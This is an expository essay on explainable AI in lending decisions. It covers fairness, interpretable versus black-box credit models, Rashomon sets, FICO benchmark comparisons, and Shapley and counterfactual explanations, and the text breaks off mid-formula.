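# Explainable AI, accuracy and moral judgement in high-stakes business decisions

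## Prediction, explanation and moral judgement in a business decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) develops methods for making the output of predictive models understandable to people. A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to estimate who will do well in a job. Many firms use them as decision support, where the model supplies a prediction or recommendation and a person makes the decision. Some of these models are too complicated for anyone to follow and others are trade secrets, so firms attach explanations to them, hoping that the person making the decision will understand the model well enough to catch its mistakes, including unfair ones. Researchers disagree about how often that happens.

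A hypothetical lender receives an application for a personal loan. Its model estimates the applicant's risk of default (failing to repay) at 26%, compared with an average of 10% among applicants. The lender's rule is to refuse any application with a risk above 20%, and a loan officer sees the score and signs the decision. The applicant's high debts relative to her income and a recent missed payment raised her estimated risk.

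### The prediction and the decision

Whether the applicant will default is a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet, but whether the lender should refuse her is a question about what to do. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue that much of the writing on fair algorithms treats the two questions as one. A lender can check its predictions by waiting to see whether about 26 of every 100 borrowers with her score default, but it has no comparable record for checking a refusal. People judge a decision by its purpose and consequences, and on the paper's view only a decision, or the whole system that produces it, can be fair or unfair.

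The 20% line shows the difference, because it does not come from the model. Scantamburlo and colleagues derive such a line from the bank's profits and losses. Let p be the probability that an applicant repays, α the profit on a repaid loan, β the loss on a default, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money to some other use. Lending brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average and refusing brings in γ, so a bank that cares only about profit lends when

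p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

For simplicity, this example takes γ to be zero. A lender that refuses applicants above a 20% risk of default lends only when p is at least 0.8, which makes sense if a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan (β = 4α). The applicant's p is 0.74, so the lender would expect to lose 0.3α by lending to her. If the lender charged more interest, a default might cost only two and a half times the profit on a repaid loan. Assuming the higher rate did not itself make her more likely to default, the refusal threshold would rise to about 29%. Her risk is 26%, so she would get the loan even though the model and her score had not changed.

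The formula counts only the bank's money. If the model is right about the risk, 74 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid, and the rule refuses all of them. Each of those mistakes costs the lender α, but the formula leaves out the cost to the applicant, who may have to borrow elsewhere on worse terms. The lender never learns which refusals were mistakes, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay, whereas a bad approval shows up in its accounts. Lending to someone who cannot repay also hurts the borrower, so concern for applicants does not always favour a higher risk cut-off.

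Many countries forbid lenders to discriminate by attributes such as sex or race, which are therefore called protected features. Deleting these features from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination because, as Scantamburlo and colleagues note, the remaining inputs can often predict them. For example, a postcode can stand in for race, which makes it a proxy feature. Even debt and missed payments, which seem ordinary for a lender to consider, may be more common in one group than in another, and how well they predict default does not determine whether it is fair to use them.

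Even with a perfect model, a lender would have to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose that 90 of 100 male applicants and 80 of 100 female applicants would repay, and that the lender approves exactly those people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, regardless of sex, but the approval rates differ, so the lender violates demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Many fairness measures conflict mathematically in this way, so someone has to choose between them. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) observes that any such definition has social goals built into it.

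The applicant may have missed the payment because her employer paid wages late that month. The model has an input for missed payments but none for late wages, whereas the loan officer can ask her what happened. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* describes the loan officer's decision as covering the terms of a loan as well as whether to grant it, so he might offer her a smaller one. A more accurate score would not settle whether late pay is a good enough reason for an exception, or what he owes to other applicants who had a similar reason and did not think to mention it.

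Different people often handle the prediction and the decision. The modeller, who may work in the bank's data science department or at an outside software company, aims for accuracy, and managers decide how to use the result. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that the decision-maker should choose the fairness measure and how much profit to give up for it, because the modeller usually lacks the context and the standing to do so. The modeller would be responsible for making a sound prediction and passing on the information the decision-maker needs. Their argument is conceptual, and they set aside the objection, based on a view some philosophers hold, that a prediction could be unfair by itself because a belief about a person can wrong her even if nobody acts on it. The lender would then have a further concern, and a good accuracy figure would still be no evidence that its refusals are right.

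### Efficiency and moral judgement

One reason for a lender to adopt a model is efficiency, which here covers accuracy, cost and speed. Accuracy is how closely the predictions match what happens. Cost is what the lender spends on each decision, including staff time, and speed is how long the applicant waits for an answer. These don't always improve together. For example, a loan officer who calls an applicant about a missed payment makes the decision slower and more expensive, and the call may make his prediction more or less accurate.

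Moral judgement here means noticing a moral issue, weighing the reasons that bear on it, and acting on the result. This is broader than everyday usage, in which a person can judge rightly and then do nothing. The division comes from the psychologist James Rest, who from 1983 developed an account of the mental processes that moral behaviour requires. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) lists his four components as moral awareness, moral judgement, moral intention and moral behaviour. Rest's "judgement" covers only the weighing of reasons, and intention and behaviour together make up the acting.

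In *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, Bebeau (2008), who worked with Rest, presents the components as four ways to go wrong. For example, a loan officer may never wonder why an applicant missed a payment. He may wonder, but talk himself into refusing her because that closes the file. He may conclude that she deserves the loan but refuse her because his bonus depends on his default rate. Or he may decide to approve her, but drop the matter when he learns that an exception needs a second signature. Bebeau warns against reading the components as a fixed sequence, because people sometimes act first and reflect afterwards. But doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the next. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, which applies Rest's model to legal training, likewise treats noticing a moral issue as distinct from judging it and as a precondition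 for doing so.

Van den Berg and colleagues looked at earlier studies that related people's general moral values to particular kinds of behaviour. The correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, so values accounted for at most 4 to 9% of the variation in behaviour. General values were also poor predictors of self-reported behaviour in their own three studies. A loan officer's answers to a questionnaire about fairness are therefore a weak guide to how he will treat the next applicant, and an experiment that only asks people whether a recommendation seemed fair measures a small part of moral judgement.

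How a case is presented also matters. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* reports that Jones, who built on Rest's components in his 1991 account of ethical decisions, held that features of the issue itself strongly affect what people decide and do. A refusal shown to the officer as a percentage on a screen may not strike him as a moral issue at all.

### Kinds of explanation and their readers

A lender can build an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the score. An example is a scorecard that adds fixed points for high debt and for each missed payment, because the loan officer can redo the sum by hand. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For a table of financial data, these constraints usually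 include using few inputs. That constraint would not help with photographs, because using only a handful of pixels does not make a model easier to understand.

The alternative is to keep a complicated model and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to explain the output afterwards without changing the model. A feature attribution, such as one that uses Shapley values, assigns a share of the score to each input. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the applicant to get her loan.

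*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), an IBM guide to explanation methods, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" more or less interchangeably, while Rudin and colleagues complain that much of the literature confuses the two. The distinction is worth keeping because a post hoc explanation is separate from the model it explains and can be wrong about it. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable and, according to Rudin and colleagues, wrongly inferred that race was important to COMPAS itself. They add that how COMPAS does depend on race remains unclear.

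Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as why this applicant scored 26%, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. Neither can replace the other, because a factor such as a missed payment might greatly affect one applicant's score but matter little across the whole loan book, where few people have missed one.

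The most useful kind of explanation depends on who is reading it. In Arya and colleagues' loan example, the loan officer wants to check a particular recommendation, and they suggest showing him similar past applicants and the outcomes of their applications. The applicant wants to know the main reasons for her refusal and what she could change. She can pay down her debt, but she can only wait for a missed payment to matter less. A developer wants to know where the model is more and less confident in order to improve it. A regulator needs to see how the whole system behaves to establish whether it complies with the law. Bank executives also want to understand the whole system, and Arya and colleagues think a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original, can help them do so. These examples come from a worked scenario, not from observing real loan officers, but they show why one explanation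 will rarely suit everyone.

Practical limits narrow the choice of explanation method further. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) lists several, including the time available, how difficult an explanation the reader can follow in that time, how loosely the explanation may approximate the model, and what the firm has to keep confidential. The loan officer may want to see similar past applicants, for example, but showing them could compromise those customers' privacy.

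Arya and colleagues also offer the loan officer a method that learns from past decisions and the reasons earlier officers wrote for them. For a new application, it gives a recommendation and a reason in the language officers use. He will probably find the reason easy to read, but it is a prediction of what a colleague would have written and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

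### From a true explanation to a better decision

Arguments for explaining models tend to share a structure. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) sets it out in summarising two earlier accounts: explanatory information leads to understanding, which helps people reach a further goal, such as a system that is safer or easier to debug. The argument becomes a chain of five claims when it is applied to the loan officer and extended to moral judgement, and each claim can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

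1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. The loan officer understands it.
3. He decides better because of it.
4. His decisions are better morally as well as financially.
5. The lender lets his judgement count.

Faithfulness, the technical term for an explanation's truth to the model, differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) notes that people tend to accept even weak explanations that have the right form. A loan officer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful.

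The loan officer may not understand even a faithful explanation. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021) points out that an accurate description of how a model produced its output can be incomprehensible to people who know little about AI, and *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) reports that how well an explanation is understood depends on who receives it. Researchers also disagree about what understanding is. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adopts a practical definition, under which a reader understands something if he has certain abilities, ranging from recognising its content to designing it himself. One could test the loan officer's understanding by asking him which way the score would move if the applicant paid off half her debt.

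Even if he can answer, he may approve and refuse the same people as before, or do worse. Following a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, and an explanation could encourage it. Rudin and colleagues warn that explaining an opaque model can give it undeserved authority. They say that interpretable models let people decide whether to trust them, and may well lead to distrust. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the recommendation when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

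A loan officer who gets better at predicting which applicants will repay has become more accurate, but he could have done so by relying more on a proxy for race. Separate evidence is therefore needed to show that his moral judgement has improved. Knowing that debt and a missed payment raised an applicant's risk score also does not justify refusing her a loan, because it does not show why refusal would be right.

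The last claim concerns the lender more than the officer. Bebeau, writing about the training of professionals, holds that a workplace's moral climate can support or weaken a person's readiness to act well, whatever his abilities. The officer may see that the applicant deserves a loan and still refuse her if the lender counts every exception against him or allows him three minutes per file.

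## Whether understandable models predict less well

A lender whose loan officers understood its model would have little need for post hoc explanations. For tables of financial data, there is only weak evidence that such a model would predict less well than a complicated one, although the published comparisons are too coarse to rule out a gap that would matter to a large lender. Many people nevertheless assume that understandable models predict less well, and call this supposed conflict the accuracy–interpretability trade-off.

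### Breiman's trade-off and a reply from credit scoring

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who described two cultures among people who analyse data in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). One group assumes a simple form for the process that produced the data, such as a risk that rises by a fixed amount with each missed payment, and estimates the amounts. The other treats the process as unknown and judges a model by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman wanted more statisticians to judge models this way, and he thought they would have to give up some clarity because "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors."

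Breiman's main example was the decision tree, which sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions. He once showed a large tree to a group of Colorado judges to explain why criminal trials in the state took so long. One branch singled out a district with longer delays, and as Breiman was leaving, he heard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and let them vote, an A+ for prediction. They got an F for interpretability because tracing a vote among 100 trees is nearly impossible.

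Breiman compared single trees with forests on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one, though the size of the gain varied widely. The error rate fell from 17.1% to 6.2% on images of handwritten digits and from 12.4% to 3.4% on a set of printed letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set with eight inputs. None of the ten concerned loans. The diabetes data are probably the most similar to loan data, because they consist of a few meaningful measurements that only partly determine the outcome. Breiman nevertheless named financial data among the kinds on which simple models are usually less accurate. He advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, which is the order that post hoc explanation follows.

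The journal printed several replies with the paper, including one from Bruce Hoadley, a researcher at Fair, Isaac (the American credit-scoring company now called FICO). The company had been selling scorecards since the 1960s, and Hoadley described how its analysts built them. In a simplified example, they start with 24 numbers, which are a customer's monthly credit card bills and payments over 12 months. From these they derive characteristics that a banker would recognise, such as how often in the last six months the customer was more than two months behind. They divide each characteristic into ranges and assign points to each range, and the customer's score is the sum of their points.

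A typical scorecard used about 15 characteristics. Hoadley had 36 available and tried using more of them. Every model with 27 or more did equally well on the test sample, so he kept the one with 27, which had 162 point weights, and called it the Fat Scorecard. Each customer falls into one range of each characteristic, so scoring someone by hand would mean adding 27 numbers. Hoadley then tried separate adjustments for overlapping groups of customers, to capture combinations of characteristics that a plain sum would miss, but none of them improved the scorecard. The Fat Scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights that a colleague had earlier fitted to the same data.

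Hoadley said he could not claim that this would happen with every data set, and he gave no accuracy figures. He also worked for a company that sold scorecards. His results do show that size can help, since the Fat Scorecard beat the thinner traditional one on all four test samples, including three from one, two and three years later. Adding complexity improved prediction up to 27 characteristics and then stopped helping.

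Hoadley also proposed a half-serious "Ping-Pong theorem". If Fair, Isaac gave Breiman its data and told him how well its best model performed, he could build a random forest that beat it. If he then revealed his result, Fair, Isaac could build a scorecard that beat the forest. The result of comparing two methods therefore depends partly on how hard each side tried. In *Comment*, Gayler (2006) argued that the nature of credit scoring pushes practitioners towards simple techniques.

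### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further than Hoadley. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and urged people making high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. It reproduced a diagram from a call for proposals by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram was not based on data and its axes had no units.

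Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes, debts and missed payments. On such data, she wrote, complex methods often perform no better than much simpler ones once someone has prepared the inputs properly. She drew partly on her team's work to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when the team could read the model, notice errors in the data and correct them. A benchmark that fixes the data in advance can't measure these gains. Her example is persuasive about how to run a project, but it comes from one team, and an analyst with a black box can also find errors in the data, though less easily.

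One of Rudin's objections to explaining black boxes is that a separate explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it were, the lender could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. This objection is strongest against surrogates, which imitate the whole model. A counterfactual explanation can be exactly right about one applicant without reproducing the rest of the model. Rudin still doubted that counterfactuals were enough, because they do not help a person combine the model's output with information from outside the database.

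The loan officer in the opening example has that problem because the model has no input for the applicant's late wages. With a scorecard he can see how many points she lost for the missed payment and consider what her score would be without that deduction, whereas with a black box he can only guess how much to adjust. Testing whether officers make better decisions when they can see the points requires experiments with people.

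Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data incorrectly. COMPAS, a proprietary score used in courts, can require more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of defendants would have at least one error in their file. Rudin compared COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But Rudin noted that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published the formula, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity.

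She acknowledged that interpretable models can be harder to build. One way to look for them is to choose the model f that minimises

error(f) + λ × size(f),

where the size of a decision tree, for example, is its number of leaves. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only when doing so reduces the error on the training data by at least one percentage point. Finding the true minimum means searching an enormous number of possible models, and older methods took shortcuts that could miss it. Deciding what would count as interpretable also takes knowledge of the field, and many firms lack analysts who can do this work. A company that charges for each prediction has a commercial reason not to try, since a customer could copy three rules onto a piece of paper.

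Rudin proposed that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A lender could make this comparison without waiting for a law, and would then know how much accuracy, if any, it gained by using the black box.

### The Rashomon set

The theoretical argument for expecting accurate simple models starts from Breiman's observation that many different models often predict about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, an analyst who wants an equation that uses five of 30 inputs can choose the five in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting equations will have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman used the effect to criticise people who fitted one simple equation and believed it described how the world worked.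 Rudin and her collaborators have since used it to argue against the trade-off he described between accuracy and simplicity.

The definition starts with a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a loss L, which could be the share of applicants a model classifies wrongly. Let f* be the model in the class with the lowest loss, and let ε be a small tolerance. The Rashomon set is

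R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model misclassifies 27% of applicants and ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that misclassifies 28% or fewer. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) defines the set using a loss that also penalizes each extra rule. It also describes the Rashomon ratio, the size of the set divided by the number of models in the class. The larger the ratio, the more likely that a simple and accurate model exists.

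Noise in the outcome makes the Rashomon set larger. An outcome is noisy if people with identical inputs can have different outcomes, as borrowers do. Suppose a group of applicants each have a 45% risk of default. A model that predicts they will all repay is wrong about 45% of them, and a model that predicts they will all default is wrong about 55%, so the better model makes only ten fewer errors per hundred people. If the inputs fully determined the outcome, the better model would make a hundred fewer. Now suppose that one applicant in ten has this 45% risk. Two models could disagree about all of these applicants and still differ by only one percentage point in overall error, so both could belong to the same Rashomon set.

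*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) describes how noise also affects the analyst's choice of models. Noisy outcomes make a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. For example, on 1,000 test cases, the measured error rate of a model with a true rate of 27% will typically be about 1.4 percentage points too high or too low, compared with 0.4 points for a model with a true rate of 2%. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in the sample it learned from and then does badly on new applicants. An analyst who notices overfitting will restrict the search to simpler models, and a larger fraction of those will perform about equally well.

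*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric argument for why a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model. Each model is a point in a space, and models that make similar predictions are close together. Suppose that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ. If a ball of radius δ fits inside the Rashomon set, the simple model within δ of its centre is also in the set and is therefore accurate. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

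The argument assumes that simple models can come close to complex ones, and that the Rashomon set is large enough, in the right places, for at least one ball to fit inside it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable because shallow decision trees can approximate deeper ones, as long as the deeper trees are not deep enough to overfit. But if default depended on an intricate combination of 20 inputs, the nearest simple model might be far away, and noise in the outcomes would not bring it closer. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that an accurate simple model exists. Even if one does, an algorithm may fail to find it.

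Rudin's wording has become stronger over time. In 2018 she wrote that a large set "probably" contains interpretable models and that she suspected such sets were common. In 2025 she wrote that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the dilemma. The mathematics supports the earlier wording better. Whether simple models predict as well also depends largely on what counts as simple. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and she thinks Breiman had in mind only linear equations and the trees he could grow on the computers of his day. An additive model, for instance, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so risk can fall with age and then level off, whereas in a linear equation it would keep falling at the same rate. Fair, Isaac's scorecards were additive models. In their 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues conceded that making a model extremely small almost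 always reduces its accuracy somewhat.

### Measured gaps on credit data

In 2018 FICO and its academic partners ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her co-authors submitted an interpretable additive model instead and won a prize from FICO. She reported that interpretable models performed as well on the data as black boxes.

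Rudin, Zhong and colleagues tested seven methods on ten separate portions of the same data, which have 23 inputs describing each person's credit history. AUC, the second measure in the table, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen person who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
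|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 72.0% ± 2.9 | 0.795 ± 0.027 |
| Neural network, eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 72.7% ± 2.3 | 0.799 ± 0.022 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |

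The additive model scored highest, and the random forest, which Breiman had graded A+ for prediction, scored lowest. Boosted trees, a popular credit scoring method that adds up a long series of small trees, did slightly worse than logistic regression, a standard linear method. FICO (2018) gave an example of a boosted model that combined 10,000 trees. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues also found a single decision tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, and an additive model using 11 of the 23 inputs that was 72.4% accurate, give or take 1.2 points.

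The table shows no visible loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model on these data, but it doesn't show that the additive model is better than boosted trees, because the differences at the top are smaller than the uncertainty in each figure. Researchers in Rudin's group built the additive model, and they may have spent more effort on it than on the methods they compared it with. We would expect a result like this from Hoadley's ping-pong game.

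According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, the data also seem to cover an unusually difficult group of borrowers, in which about as many people default as repay. An ordinary lender sees far fewer defaults. The comparison also leaves out tabular foundation models, a newer kind of neural network trained on many tables in advance so that it can make predictions for a new one. A lender would have to test whether an additive model predicts as well as one of these on the lender's own data.

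The methods in the table reached similar accuracy in different ways. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling a measure of how much available credit people were using raised the logistic regression's loss by 23% but made no difference to the two-layer additive model. The additive model depended more on recent credit inquiries, and the boosted trees on a risk estimate from an outside source. So the reasons a lender gives for refusing someone may depend on which of several similarly accurate models it chose, even if each explanation accurately describes its model.

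The choice can also affect groups of applicants. Ciaperoni and colleagues plotted many rule sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules, for predicting reoffending. Their accuracy ranged from 56% to 65%, and they varied widely in how close they came to demographic parity by race and by sex. Nine points is a wide range for models to count as "about equally good", but the plot included two rule sets with similar accuracy and very different results by race. A lender in that position would have to decide for itself whether to use the model with the smaller disparity, which it could do with little loss of accuracy.

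### Where complex models do better

Neural networks have a clear advantage on raw data such as images, sound and free text. A single pixel or letter means almost nothing alone, so the model has to learn which combinations matter, and a short list of rules about pixels can't capture them. Breiman's 2001 results on digits and letters also favoured the more complex model, with forests making about a third as many errors as single trees. Rudin does not dispute the advantage, but argues that interpretability can be built into the neural network. She cites a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with parts of photographs it learned from, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and is about as accurate as the network it was based on. A reader can see what this classifier compares, but still can't follow how it calculates that two heads are alike, as he could follow the points on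 a scorecard.

In her 2025 paper, Rudin instead distinguishes between noisy and noise-free problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with the same record may behave differently. She says that complex networks have had little impact on noisy problems. The two distinctions often coincide, but not when a lender tries to predict default from the letter an applicant wrote with her application, because the input is raw text and the outcome is noisy. A neural network might extract useful information from the letter, but the noise would limit how much any model could gain from it.

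A lender can sometimes split such a task in two. A neural network could read the income from a photograph of a payslip, and a scorecard could then use that figure. A clerk can check the figure against the payslip. Analysts at Fair, Isaac did something similar by hand when they turned 24 bills and payments into a count of late months.

### What a small gap is worth

A difference between models that is too small for researchers to detect can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a lender makes 100,000 loans, and a complex model would reduce its default rate by 0.2 percentage points. That is 200 fewer defaults, and if each costs the lender £5,000, the model saves it £1 million. The accuracy figures in the FICO comparison are uncertain by about two points, ten times the difference in this example. To measure an accuracy of 73% with a standard error of 0.1 points, a lender would need roughly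 200,000 test cases. It would need fewer to compare two models on the same applicants, because the models would make the same prediction for most of them.

A difference of one percentage point in error rate would therefore cost this lender £5 million on 100,000 loans if all the additional errors were defaults. Researchers might reasonably set the tolerance ε at one point and treat two such models as equally good.

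But greater accuracy does not always save money. The lender in the opening example refuses applicants whose risk is above 20%. If a better model lowers someone's estimated risk from 5% to 3%, she gets the loan either way, and the lender gains nothing from the improvement unless it uses the score to set her interest rate. Hoadley gave the example of fraud detection, where staff may have time to check only 0.5% of transactions. The firm wants the costliest frauds to be in that 0.5%, and a model can become more accurate overall without picking out more of them. He complained that analysts fitted models to one measure and then promoted them on the basis of another.

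The £1 million also leaves out the cost of building, checking and explaining a more complicated model. Applicant populations change, which is partly why Fair, Isaac redeveloped some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. An advantage of 0.2 points on last year's applicants may therefore not last until the next rebuild. To find out whether a more complicated model is worth the money, a lender would do best to compare the models on its own recent applicants, at its own cut-off, and measure the result in pounds.

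### What finance professionals put first

Finance professionals do not seem to see the choice of model as a simple trade of accuracy for clarity. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 of them between April and November 2025, including developers, managers and analysts at banks, consultancies and AI vendors. They asked each person to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and then to explain the order. The researchers used the rankings to start discussion and did not analyse them statistically. Most of the interviewees worked in Europe, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

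Accuracy and compliance were preconditions for using an AI system. One interviewee said that a client who got a wrong answer would never use the tool again. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a financial firm would not get approval for a system it could not explain. Two people at the same bank said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes in decision-making, but Evite and colleagues cite no regulation to support this. Some people ranked compliance low because they took it for granted, so the rankings alone are weak evidence of what interviewees considered important.

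Speed and cost limited what a firm could do. Developers were happy to leave a program running overnight, but financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case, and one interviewee thought nobody would use a model that took an hour to answer. Explanations can also take a lot of time and computing power to produce, and exact Shapley values are a well-known example.

Evite and colleagues call accuracy, compliance and ease of understanding a "trilemma", but their interviews do not show that a firm can have only two of the three. If several models are accurate enough for a firm's purpose, it can choose the one its staff understand. Some interviewees said they would accept less accuracy for an understandable model, but the paper does not establish how much less. Interviews are also likely to miss projects that firms quietly abandoned.

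Once a system had met the other requirements, whether people adopted it depended on how easy it was to understand. The most detailed case came from a developer whose bank used black-box models to offer credit cards based on unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to its app or used a cash machine. He said the bank's credit card base grew by 40%, but did not say how an interpretable model would have done with the same data. Colleagues on the business side could not understand his chart of feature attributions because they were used to regression coefficients. He therefore sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the score, those that lowered it, and those whose effect was more complicated.

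## How explanations are computed

A lender that keeps a complicated model needs a separate way to explain its scores. Most post hoc methods run the model on altered versions of an applicant's file and compare the results, without looking inside the model. They differ in how they alter the file and summarise the results, so two methods can explain the same score differently without either being wrong. In their review of earlier research, Evite and colleagues describe SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as standard where financial firms use complex models.

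### Shapley values

The applicant's estimated risk is 26%, against an average of 10%, and a feature attribution has to divide those 16 points between her debt-to-income ratio and her missed payment. Suppose the estimate would be 16% if the lender knew only her debt ratio, and 14% if it knew only about the missed payment. If the lender considers the debt ratio first, it adds 6 points (from 10% to 16%), but if the lender considers it second, it adds 12 (from 14% to 26%). The missed payment adds 4 points or 10. Shapley values are the averages over the two orders:

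debt ratio: ½ × (6 + 12) = 9 points

missed payment: ½ × (4 + 10) = 7 points

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this calculation in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to paying employees when you know how much profit the company would make with any combination of them at work. For a set F of M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

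φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the estimate when the lender knows only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always ½.

Lundberg and Lee built the SHAP method on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that it is the only additive way of assigning credit that has three properties. First, the attributions and the starting value add up to the prediction, as in 10 + 9 + 7 = 26. Second, a missing input gets no credit. Third, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. The proof takes v as given, so it does not show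 how to work out what the model would estimate without a fact.

The two facts also raise the risk more together than separately. Alone, they add 6 and 4 points, and the other 6 of the 16 points appear only when both are present. The formula splits those 6 points equally between the facts, giving totals of 9 and 7. A loan officer who sees only these totals cannot tell that the facts interact, and would probably assume that removing the debt problem would lower the risk by 9 points, when it would actually lower it by 12.

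### Counterfactual explanations

The attributions explain the applicant's score, but her refusal also depends on the lender's 20% cut-off. With a typical debt ratio her risk would be 14%, and without the missed payment it would be 16%. Either change would get her the loan, so it is equally true that the lender refused her because of her debts and that it refused her because of the missed payment. She cannot learn this from the ranking of 9 to 7, or use it to decide which of the two to change.

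*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs for which changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. Changing both of the applicant's facts would also get her the loan, but the pair does not count as an explanation because one change is enough. The table shows what happens if the lender keeps the same model but moves the cut-off.

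| Lender refuses above | Changes that would get her the loan | Attributions for the score (debt, missed payment) | Attributions for the decision (debt, missed payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Either one | 9, 7 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 15% | Debt ratio | 9, 7 | 1, 0 |
| 12% | Both together | 9, 7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The last column applies the Shapley formula to the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. This helps at 15%, but the attributions are the same at 20% and 12%, even though she needs one change at 20% and two at 12%.

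Fernández-Loría and his co-authors found the same pattern in real data. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of 71,938 loans from the lending platform LendingClub and simulated a lender that refused anyone with a risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the size of the loan and the applicant's income. Each had an attribution of 0.5, and changing either alone would have led to approval. When they lowered the cut-off by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the attributions were still 0.5 each. The example shows that this can happen with a realistic model, but not how often it does.

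Counterfactuals also have a practical problem: one applicant can have many of them, and someone has to decide which to show. When the researchers allowed changes to all 12 inputs, the same applicant had 15 counterfactual explanations.

With two facts, a lender can try every combination. With more, it needs a search. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) looks for an altered file x′ that minimises

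λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

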